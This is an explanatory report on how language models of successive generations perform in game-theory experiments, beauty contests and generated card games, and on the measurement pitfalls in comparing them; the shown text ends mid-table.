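# Strategic and Negotiation Skill Across Generations of Language Models: What the Tests Show

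## What strategic competence means here and how it is scored

Large language models are programs trained on huge collections of text to continue a passage, and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers have also had them play games, haggle over prices and act as governments in simulated crises, partly because people already ask these models for advice on negotiations and investments. If a newer model wins more games than an older one, that alone doesn't show that it is a better strategist. It may win more because it has stopped making illegal moves, because it was given more time to reason, or because the game appeared in its training data.

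The models in these studies belong to three stages. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, only continued the text a user typed, so getting it to play a game meant writing a passage that a move would naturally complete. From 2022, chat models such as GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 were also trained on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is adjusted towards the ones they prefer. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025, and many models now have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long they reason before answering. The last two stages overlap. Kader and Lee (2025) point out in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that chat models built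 after o1 have probably learned from reasoning models' output and may have gained some of their skill that way.

In this report, strategic competence is the ability to choose actions that serve a given goal when the result also depends on what others choose. Kader and Lee's definition centers on predicting other people's actions and adapting to them. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) requires only a principled way of weighing one's options in an interactive setting. This looser definition is useful because in some games a player can follow an unbeatable strategy without predicting anyone, and that player should count as competent.

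### Game theory from one table

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell in the game's payoff table gives your points first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
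|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that scores highest against a given strategy of the other players. In a single round of this game, the best response is always to defect, because defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The only one here is for both players to defect, which gives them 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Regret is how many fewer points a chosen action scores than the best one available, so cooperating has a regret of 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator.

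The two players' points can add up to 2, 5 or 6, so the players can gain by cooperating but also compete for points. This makes the game mixed-motive, like most negotiations. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, whatever one side gains the other loses.

Poker also has hidden information, which a small change would add to the game in the payoff table. Suppose each player secretly draws a card, and a red card cuts its holder's reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2. A red-card holder who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p expects 3p points from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from defecting. Cooperating is better only when p is above one half, and p depends on the other player's card, which the red-card holder cannot see.

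Repeating the game also changes which strategy scores best. In Affonso's tests, the models played ten rounds and knew the number in advance. One opponent was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, always defecting scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Always cooperating scores 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last scores 32, the highest possible total.

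### Skill, disposition and legal play

A disposition is what a model tends to do, as distinct from how well it does it. Among OpenAI's small models, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither change by itself shows a gain or loss of skill, because the right amount of cooperation depends on the opponent. GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection is almost optimal against a player who always defects, but it earns less than half the available points against tit-for-tat.

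The experiment measures a tendency to cooperate, which can be scored only against a stated goal. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth and last, which is what a player interested only in points should do. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. That loses points, but someone who has to deal with the same partner again might want an adviser that does this.

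Rule-following means making legal moves, keeping to the required format and computing payoffs correctly, while judgment means choosing well among the legal options. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played Connect Four. Each model won all ten games against a random opponent but lost all ten to a tree-search program, which rates positions by playing out random continuations and makes occasional mistakes. With perfect play on both sides the game lasts 41 moves, at least 20 per player, but the models lost after about ten of their own. They knew the rules well enough to win, so their losses show poor judgment. Ten games per model is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain thirty losses without a win.

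The reverse check is to confirm that every model understands the rules and then see whether play still differs. Kader and Lee asked each of six models a set of comprehension questions 25 times. All six knew the rules and could name a good reply when told what the other players had chosen. The reasoning models still went at least one or two steps further than the chat models in reasoning about what the other players would think (a count known as level-k reasoning), and misunderstanding the rules cannot explain that difference. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), a tournament of computer-generated card games, removed most of the need to follow rules by giving the model a menu of legal actions at every turn. The software had to replace an unreadable answer with a random legal action on at most 0.33% of moves.

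### Three kinds of score

Testers can score play against a fixed standard, against people, or against other models.

For small games, the fixed standard is a solver, a program that finds the best move by exhaustive search. Rada and Lisý used one for tic-tac-toe and counted only positions where a player could make a mistake. GPT-5 nano found an optimal move 88.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 99.5%. Such scores mean the same thing regardless of when a model was released, so they suit comparisons across generations better than the alternatives.

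Comparing a model's moves with perfect play works less well for very easy games and very large ones. The strongest models already play the stone-taking game Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a better model could hardly score higher. Nobody can solve the large games, so testers have no perfect play to compare against. In chess, they instead use centipawn loss, a strong engine's estimate of how much each move worsened the position. Shadarevian and colleagues could solve 27 of their 50 card games, and in those GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. The hardest games, where the models differed most, were too big to solve.

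A player can also have zero regret against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy for others to exploit. Always playing rock has zero regret against someone who picks rock, paper and scissors at random, but anyone who notices the habit can win every round. Shadarevian and colleagues found a similar habit in the strongest model, which almost always gives the same answer where equilibrium play would randomize.

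Most readers probably want a comparison with people, but the result depends on which people. Kader and Lee compared their models with subjects from experiments that other researchers had published between 1995 and 2022. Those subjects did not receive the models' prompts. A model that can out-think the average laboratory subject also may not be able to out-think an expert.

Where solvers do not exist and human opponents cost too much, testers have the models play each other and turn the results into ratings. The best-known system is Elo, which comes from chess. A player with rating Ra who meets a player with rating Rb has an expected score of

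E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. If the first player leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76, so a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction. The same gap could separate two beginners or two grandmasters. A rating from games between models therefore cannot by itself show how far any of them is from human or perfect play. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Google DeepMind's chess leaderboard, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. This was good evidence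 that the newer models were stronger in that pool, but it did not show how well they played by human standards.

Scoring against a fixed outside reference solves the problem. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives a program that plays perfectly a score of zero and scores everything else relative to it. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play a chess engine at levels whose approximate chess.com ratings were already known, then found the rating that best fitted each model's results.

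Ratings also have the weakness of assuming that strength can be measured on a single scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, the ratings still converge, but *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the values they converge to depend on how often each pair plays. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that the same model's Elo rating from programming contests could also change drastically with the choice of contests, the order of submissions and chance.

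### What a fair comparison across generations needs

A true generational comparison gives every model the same task, prompt and scoring. Affonso's study comes close. Its sixteen mostly small models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while its nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-5.4's cooperation rate of 48.4% is not clear evidence of a recovery from GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%, because the two faced different mixes of opponents, and how much a model cooperates depends heavily on its opponent. The evidence for a decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano is stronger because both were tested under the same design. Nano models are a smaller class than Minis, so the fairest comparison is among Minis, where cooperation still fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini.

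A stitched comparison takes the old model's result from one paper and the new model's from another, which is easy to do with the published literature. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes repeated games with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside a separate prisoner's dilemma study of GPT-3.5 and two Llama models. A difference between results from the two studies may reflect the experiments as well as the models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most work on strategic behavior tested bare models with a scripted prompt, without added reasoning steps or tools. Comparing those results with a current agent's therefore mixes the effect of any added reasoning steps and tools with the effect of a newer model.

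Even an identical test can favor the newer model through contamination, which means that test material or close copies of it appear in the training data. Each generation trains on later text, which includes more papers about the tests. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, examined an experiment in which groups of models had seemed to invent shared conventions. They described the set-up to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most recognized a coordination game and knew the best move after a success, and many could predict how the whole group would end up. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that scores on the courtroom video game *Ace Attorney* correlated with how closely a model could reproduce the script, until a changed prompt removed the correlation.

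To test whether models were relying on memory, Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a contest to claim three numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15, which has the same structure, and then added 5 to every number. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5% on the harder version, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 99.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 99.1% but named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries, so it was probably doing more than recalling memorized moves. However, the models often identified the game in the milder versions, and Barrie and Törnberg doubt that surface changes can hide a familiar structure. Generating new games, as Shadarevian and colleagues do, is a stronger remedy because it rules out a memorized solution. Models can still use general knowledge of betting and bluffing, but that is part of the skill.

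A change in prompt format can also be mistaken for progress. In Kolasani and colleagues' chess tests against a random player, OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3 out of 100 when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves through separate commands. It scored 96.7 when the prompt supplied both and it only had to move. Such changes did not help every model equally. The gap between o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini was 1.7 points when the prompt included the earlier moves and 50 points when the models could not look up legal moves. With 30 games per setting, some of that difference is noise, but it is too large to be all noise. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found in four models that the wording of the prisoner's dilemma and the format of the persona given to the player changed both payoffs and cooperation.

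A scaffold (the prompts, memory or planning steps that a tester adds around a model) can also change its score. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the scaffold moved GPT-5's result on a coding benchmark by up to 11%. Epoch AI also found that, in one case, an open model performed the same at all three reasoning-effort levels because the setting was lost between OpenRouter, which relays requests to hosting companies, and the company running the model.

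Reasoning effort is the hardest of these to set aside, because reasoning models differ from their predecessors largely in their ability to benefit from longer thinking. But it is still a setting, and changing it can affect results as much as moving to a new model generation. In the GENSTRAT tournament, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 0.47 chips per game ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played identical deals at low and high effort, it did 0.53 chips per game better at high effort. The other three models tested this way gained less, and chance could explain their gains. A tester who ran the older model at low effort and the newer one at high effort could therefore report roughly twice the real difference between them.

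## Short game-theory experiments

A game that ends after one move avoids many of these complications. The tester explains the rules in one prompt and the model gives one answer, with no scaffold and little chance of an illegal move. Because the players choose at the same time, a good answer usually depends on predicting what the others will do. Testers can use such games to estimate how many steps of "they think that I think" an answer reflects, and can measure consistency by asking the same question many times. The games cannot show whether a model can carry out a long plan or change course when an opponent surprises it. They also cannot show how it would act with real money or lives at stake, because the points are worth nothing. Some of the experiments below repeat the same game for about ten rounds, which tests adaptation only in a simple form.

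### The beauty contest

In the beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

People who choose at random will average 50. A player who expects this should answer two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to answer 33.3 should answer 22.2, and one who expects 22.2 should answer 14.8. A level-k player answers 50 × (2/3)^k. As k increases, the answers approach 0, which is the Nash equilibrium because if everyone answers 0, nobody can do better by changing their answer.

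Against ordinary people, though, 0 usually loses. Affonso puts the typical human first guess at about 37. Suppose you play against ten people whose guesses average 37. Your own guess slightly changes the average, and therefore the target.

| Your level | Your answer | Two-thirds of the average | You miss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 1.5 |
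| 3 | 14.8 | 23.3 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 23.0 | 13.1 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

The ideal answer is about 24. The level 2 answer comes close, while the equilibrium answer does almost as badly as 50. Any opponent who named a number between 0 and 44.8 would beat the equilibrium answer.

Many studies score a model by its level of reasoning, so an answer of 0 earns the highest possible score. A model could get that score by repeating a textbook, even though 0 would be a poor choice against these opponents. In the two-player version, however, 0 is also the best answer, because the lower number always wins and 0 can never lose.

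### How many steps the models take

Kader and Lee first posted their study of this game in December 2024. The October 2025 revision compares three chat models with three reasoning models. Each model gave 100 answers in the one-shot beauty contest.

Under the level-k rule, each player expects everyone else to be exactly one level lower. Kader and Lee also used a looser rule, the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. Those players' answers would average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the two-step player answers 26.7 instead of the 22.2 expected under the level-k rule.

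The table gives estimates of τ for three versions of the beauty contest and two other games. The first three models are the chat models.

| | Beauty contest, 11 players | Number of players not stated | Target of 4/3 | Guessing game | Money request game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.83 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
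| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.22 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 2.15 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| People | 0.00 | 3.01 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that the chat models generally fell short of people, while the reasoning models often matched or exceeded them. The reasoning models' advantage over the chat models is fairly clear. The comparison with people is weaker, because the human data come from different experiments, and the human estimate is 0.00 in one version of the game and 3.01 in a nearly identical one. Depending on which experiment is used, either all six models beat people or only o1 does.

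In the guessing game, two players each have their own range of numbers and their own multiplier, and each tries to guess the number that equals the other's guess times their own multiplier. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered questions about these rules correctly, but when the prompt gave the opponent's guess and asked for the best reply, they were wrong almost every time. Kader and Lee therefore left both models out. A model that can't work out the best reply to a known guess is failing to follow the rules, so its judgment can't yet be tested.

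People did much better than most of the models in the money request game. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The safe request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. The best response to 11 is 20, so this reasoning never settles on one answer.

Five of the six models showed no measurable steps of reasoning when the target was four-thirds of the average, a version that should be easy for a model that understands the beauty contest. In this version, the level-k answers rise from 50 to 66.7 and 88.9, then hit the upper limit of 100. Kader and Lee suspect that the training data mostly cover versions in which the answers fall. If so, part of the high score in the standard game comes from familiarity. Feedback helped. When each model played ten rounds in a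 group with copies of itself and saw the average after every round, all except Gemini 1.5 Flash got close to the equilibrium in both versions.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 one-shot games, 30 times each. Their τ also stands for the average number of steps, but their formula allows for mistakes. A level-k player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

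exp(γ × k × U)

where U is the payoff the player expects from the action and γ is a number fitted separately for each game, to allow for differences between games. At level 0 the exponent is zero, so every action is equally likely. The higher the level, the more reliably the player picks the action that it expects to pay most.

OpenAI's o3-mini came first or tied for first in seven of the 13 games, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in five. OpenAI's o1 led four games outright and tied for first in two more. None of the three did well in every game. In the basic zero-sum game, o1 scored 4.74 and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.08. In the basic mixed-motive game, o1 scored 0.14, while IBM's Granite 3.1 MoE, with only about 3 billion parameters, led with 3.90. Larger models did not always score higher, even within one family. In the basic zero-sum game, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 0.99, and the version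 with 8 billion scored 1.30.

Some of these low scores may reflect an inclination to cooperate. Under the formula, any player above level 0 should favor defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A model that often cooperates therefore gets a low τ, whether it misunderstood the game or was inclined to cooperate. The researchers give the prisoner's dilemma as their example of a mixed-motive game, so o1's 0.14 does not necessarily mean that it reasoned badly.

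Jia and colleagues also asked 13 of the models to reason step by step before answering. This raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic zero-sum game but lowered it from 4.23 to 0.56 in a game with hidden information about the opponent. GPT-4o's score fell from 1.54 to 0.51 in the zero-sum game and rose from 1.95 to 3.07 in the hidden-information game. Across all the games, the prompt mostly helped models that had started with low scores. Researchers who add such a prompt for one generation and not for another could therefore mistake its effect for an improvement or decline between generations.

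### Beliefs about the opponent

A level score reflects both what a model expects others to do and whether it responds well to that expectation. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested these separately in eight models. They first told each model how deeply its opponent would reason and checked whether it chose the best response. They used the beauty contest, the money request game and a new payoff table with six actions per player and no story, which a model could not have memorized.

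When the prompt required it, most of the models, and the reasoning models in particular, could respond correctly even to opponents who reasoned many steps ahead. Errors in the beauty contest came largely from arithmetic, because each step requires another multiplication. Allowing answers to be 10% off instead of 5% often improved the scores noticeably.

The researchers then let the models form their own expectations and varied only the description of the opponent. Against people, OpenAI's o3 most often gave the level-2 answer. Against other language models, experts or itself, it usually gave the equilibrium answer. DeepSeek-R1 also gave the level-2 answer against people, but only the level-3 answer against other language models. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, most often gave the level-4 answer against people.

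Against the ten people in the first table, o3's typical answer of 22.2 would miss the target by 1.5, while DeepSeek-V3's 9.9 would miss by 13.1. DeepSeek-V3 would rank higher on depth of reasoning alone, but o3 shows better judgment because its answer reflects a more accurate idea of how people play.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. When the prompt did not describe the opponent, o3-mini usually gave the equilibrium answer, but it dropped to level 2 when told it was playing people. A beauty contest score from a prompt that does not identify the other players therefore depends partly on the model's default assumption about them. A newer model could score lower than its predecessor simply because it answers as if it were playing ordinary people.

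In the money request game, the equilibrium is to choose at random among several amounts, with particular probabilities. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that several models picked amounts in the equilibrium, but each kept returning to one or two of them. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, barely changed this. An opponent who noticed the amount a model picked most often could ask for one less and collect the bonus. The strongest model in GENSTRAT's card games could be exploited in a similar way because it also failed to randomize.

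### Unfamiliar payoff tables

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's success depends on recognizing the game. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, randomly generated zero-sum payoff tables and asked for equilibrium strategies for both players. The model had answered textbook games perfectly. On the random tables, counting the best of four attempts at each, it succeeded on 34% of those with two actions per player, 18% of those with three and 2% of those with five. Simply choosing the single action with the best worst case succeeded on 72% of the two-action tables.

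An answer passed if its exploitability was below 0.10. Nie and colleagues calculate exploitability by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, then dividing by twice the range of the payoffs. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. The equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. If one player chooses heads 60% of the time instead, the other can gain 0.2 points per round. The payoffs range from −1 to 1, so the exploitability is 0.2/4, or 0.05, and the answer passes. If one player always chooses heads, the exploitability is 1/4, or 0.25, and the answer fails.

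This measure is also less sensitive to small payoff changes than a comparison with a solver's answer. Nie and colleagues prove that if no payoff changes by more than d, the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies (before the division) changes by at most 2d. The equilibrium strategy, however, can change abruptly. In matching pennies, it is half heads and half tails for any stakes above zero. At zero stakes, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a solver might return "always heads". A test that marks a model by its distance from the solver's strategy could then fail an answer that earns the same payoff.

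Showing Qwen3.5-9B three solved examples cut its success on the two-action tables from 34% to 10%. Fine-tuning on solved tables with two or three actions raised its success on five-action tables from 2% to 61%, so a model of that size can learn the task. Some failures came from formatting instead. The larger Qwen3-32B gave a readable answer only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its strategy. After being trained to write out its working, the smaller model gave readable answers to 93% of tables with twelve actions but succeeded on only 4% of them, so those failures came mostly from poor strategy.

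The experiment is a good reason to distrust scores from famous games, but it provides little evidence about the strongest models. The reasoning models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested did well on an unfamiliar table with six actions, although their task was easier because replying to a known level of play takes less calculation than finding the exact probabilities of an equilibrium.

### Trends in cooperation

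Affonso's study is the broadest of these, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions across 25 models and 38 games. The models behaved alike in competition and coordination. Their coordination rates were all between 0.62 and 0.85. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination rates and 0.11 for strategic depth.

This convergence does not show that the models are equally skilled. Affonso's depth score turns a beauty contest guess into a level, so a guess nearer 0 scores higher whatever the opponents do. One of the five depth games also has a faulty reference answer. In Affonso's version of the money request game, if the two requests total more than 20, the player who asks for less gets that amount and the other gets nothing. The lowest allowed request is 11, so the total is always above 20. Players should therefore undercut each other until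 both ask for 11, but Affonso lists 15 as the equilibrium.

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% to 71.5%. It fell across OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, but the larger models did not follow these trends. Among the larger models that played the same fixed opponents, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these models played only 56 to 90 trials, so each rate could be off by six to ten percentage points.

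These are changes in disposition, and a tester can score them only against a stated goal. Affonso planned versions of the games with different goals but did not run them at scale.

How a model responds to its opponent is more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 12.5% of the time after the other player cooperated and 6.1% after a defection. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%, so the newer model rewarded cooperation and punished defection much more sharply. GPT-4o Mini also distinguished between the two, at 67.2% and 18.3%, but GPT-5 Nano hardly did, at 2.1% and 1.0%. Against an opponent who reciprocates, Gemini 3 Flash would probably earn more points than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-5 Nano fewer than GPT-4o Mini. A tester would still have to specify the goal and the opponents and compare the points before calling either change a gain or loss of skill.

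In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told every model to maximize its own points. They started from the claim, reported in two 2025 papers, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Their results only partly support it. In four single-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma, all the recent models defected almost every time, even Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off and a small Qwen model that does not reason at length. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The models therefore split by age rather than by whether they reasoned, although Tewolde and colleagues, like Kader and Lee, suspect that recent chat models have learned from the output of reasoning models.

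With this goal, the decline in cooperation is an improvement, since defecting is always the best response in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that one action was always better but still chose at random to be unpredictable, which was a mistake rather than generosity. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14.

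The same recent models cooperated much more when they had a selfish reason to. When each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner, the average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59. When the players could agree on binding payments to each other, it reached 0.80. But when they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, it rose only to between 0.23 and 0.32, depending on how much of the record they saw.

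This largely reconciles the two studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both, defected in CoopEval's single rounds but cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's mostly ten-round games. Affonso's data also include three direct comparisons between a chat model and a reasoning counterpart. With reasoning, cooperation went from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3 to 36.6% for DeepSeek-R1. These comparisons give little sign that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative in repeated games.

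The number of rounds may not fully explain the difference between the two studies' results. When players know a game has ten rounds, they have no more reason to cooperate in the last one than in a single-round game, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of Affonso's final rounds. CoopEval's instruction to maximize one's own points may account for the difference, but neither study tested the same game with and without that instruction.

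## Card and betting games played against other models

Unlike the beauty contest, which takes one answer, a card game requires several decisions in a row. The player learns a little after each one and has to act without seeing the other hand. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test that included such games. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models on ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Nim, liar's dice and Kuhn poker, a form of poker played with a three-card deck.

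The score is the difference between the two players' points divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the four games without luck or hidden information, the models easily beat a player who moved at random but scored −1 against a tree-search program. In most of the other games they scored close to 0 against the program, and GPT-4 beat it at Kuhn poker. Luck pulls scores towards 0, so scores close to 0 in these games are only weak evidence of good play. GPT-4's average score against GPT-3.5 was 0.13, or about 56% of the points.

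The models completed at least 90% of their games, so illegal moves were not the main problem. Duan and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's mistakes by hand. In 45% of them, the model had a sensible plan but made a move that didn't fit it. In a third, it missed an immediate win or loss.

### Games that no model has seen

Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT to generate new card games because fixed sets of games become too easy and end up in training data. A random seed determines the deck, hand size, betting order and a series of phases, which can include auctions, simultaneous choices and peeks at hidden cards. The software assembles the rulebook from the same parts. It then simulates 2,000 rounds of random play and rejects a game if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided rounds. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed from each other as much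 as possible.

One of these games uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips in the pot. Between two rounds of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of losing a chip, and then both draw another card. The player with the higher card total wins the pot, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3. A king is therefore worth 10 points instead of 13, the same as a ten, so a player who values kings as they would in ordinary poker will bet on the wrong hands.

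Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine of the models played in a first block in April and May 2026, and three newer ones played in September. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals. Every pair of models that met played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so neither could gain from better cards or a better seat.

The score for a match is the margin, which is the chips one model gains minus the chips the other gains. If a model wins 4 chips in one seat and loses 3 in the other, its margins are +8 and −6, for an average of +1. Shadarevian and colleagues then gave each model a strength α so that the differences fit the observed margins as closely as possible:

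margin of i over j = α_i − α_j + error

The twelve strengths add up to zero, so a model with a strength of +0.5 should have an average margin of half a chip per game against an average member of this field.

| Model | Strength, chips per game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
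| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

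The clearest progress between generations is from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose intervals do not overlap. Size class also matters a lot, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but much weaker.

The top models' intervals overlap, and the September models have no clear lead. GPT-6 Astra's average margin over GPT-5.4 was only 0.02 chips across 260 paired deals. Claude Fable 5.1 tied with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, but judging by the model identifiers, Sonnet ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Fable only at high. The tie may therefore understate Fable's ability.

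Illegal or unreadable answers were too rare to explain the gaps between models, and Llama, which finished two chips behind everyone else, gave none in 25,945 moves. Misunderstanding of the rules is harder to exclude, because the rulebooks run from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters. Llama did worse in larger games, and more than half of that effect disappeared when Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for rulebook length. But much of the bottom three models' weakness came from simple errors of judgment. Deals in which they held weak hands accounted for 56% of their deficit against the top six, and the single error that lost them the most was calling a bet with such a hand.

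Shadarevian and colleagues measured how far each game was from two small poker games and found that the stronger models' lead tended to grow with distance. Once they allowed for the games' complexity, distance made no difference to the lead. If the stronger models won because they knew more about poker, their lead should be largest in the games most like it.

### The ceiling at perfect play

Shadarevian and colleagues had ten models play both seats of the 27 solved games against an equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, which is indistinguishable from breaking even, while the three weakest models lost 0.88.

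Against an equilibrium strategy, no model could have done better than break even on average across the two seats. Suppose that with perfect play on both sides, the first seat wins v chips on average and the second loses v. An equilibrium strategy does at least this well in either seat, whatever the opponent does. A model playing against it can therefore average at most v in the first seat and −v in the second, or 0 across both. Once one generation of models averages 0, the next cannot average more, even if it is a stronger player overall.

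Scores for individual decisions flatten in the same way. In the 24 solved games that the researchers scored move by move, GPT-6 Astra made zero-regret decisions 99.1% of the time, so a successor could gain less than one percentage point. The frontier models as a group chose a zero-regret action 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest, while the weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98.6% in every third. That consistency is better evidence of an advance over the earlier frontier models than its place in the ranking, although only two games from the hardest third were small enough to score.

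GPT-6 Astra's failure to randomize, mentioned earlier, did it little harm in these games. If it played all its other moves at equilibrium, an opponent who knew its habits could win only about 0.02 chips per deal by exploiting them.

Most of the unsolved games are too large for a solver. In the harder games, the gaps between models stayed wide. The next table shows the strength of five models by game difficulty.

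| | Easiest 16 games | Middle 17 | Hardest 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
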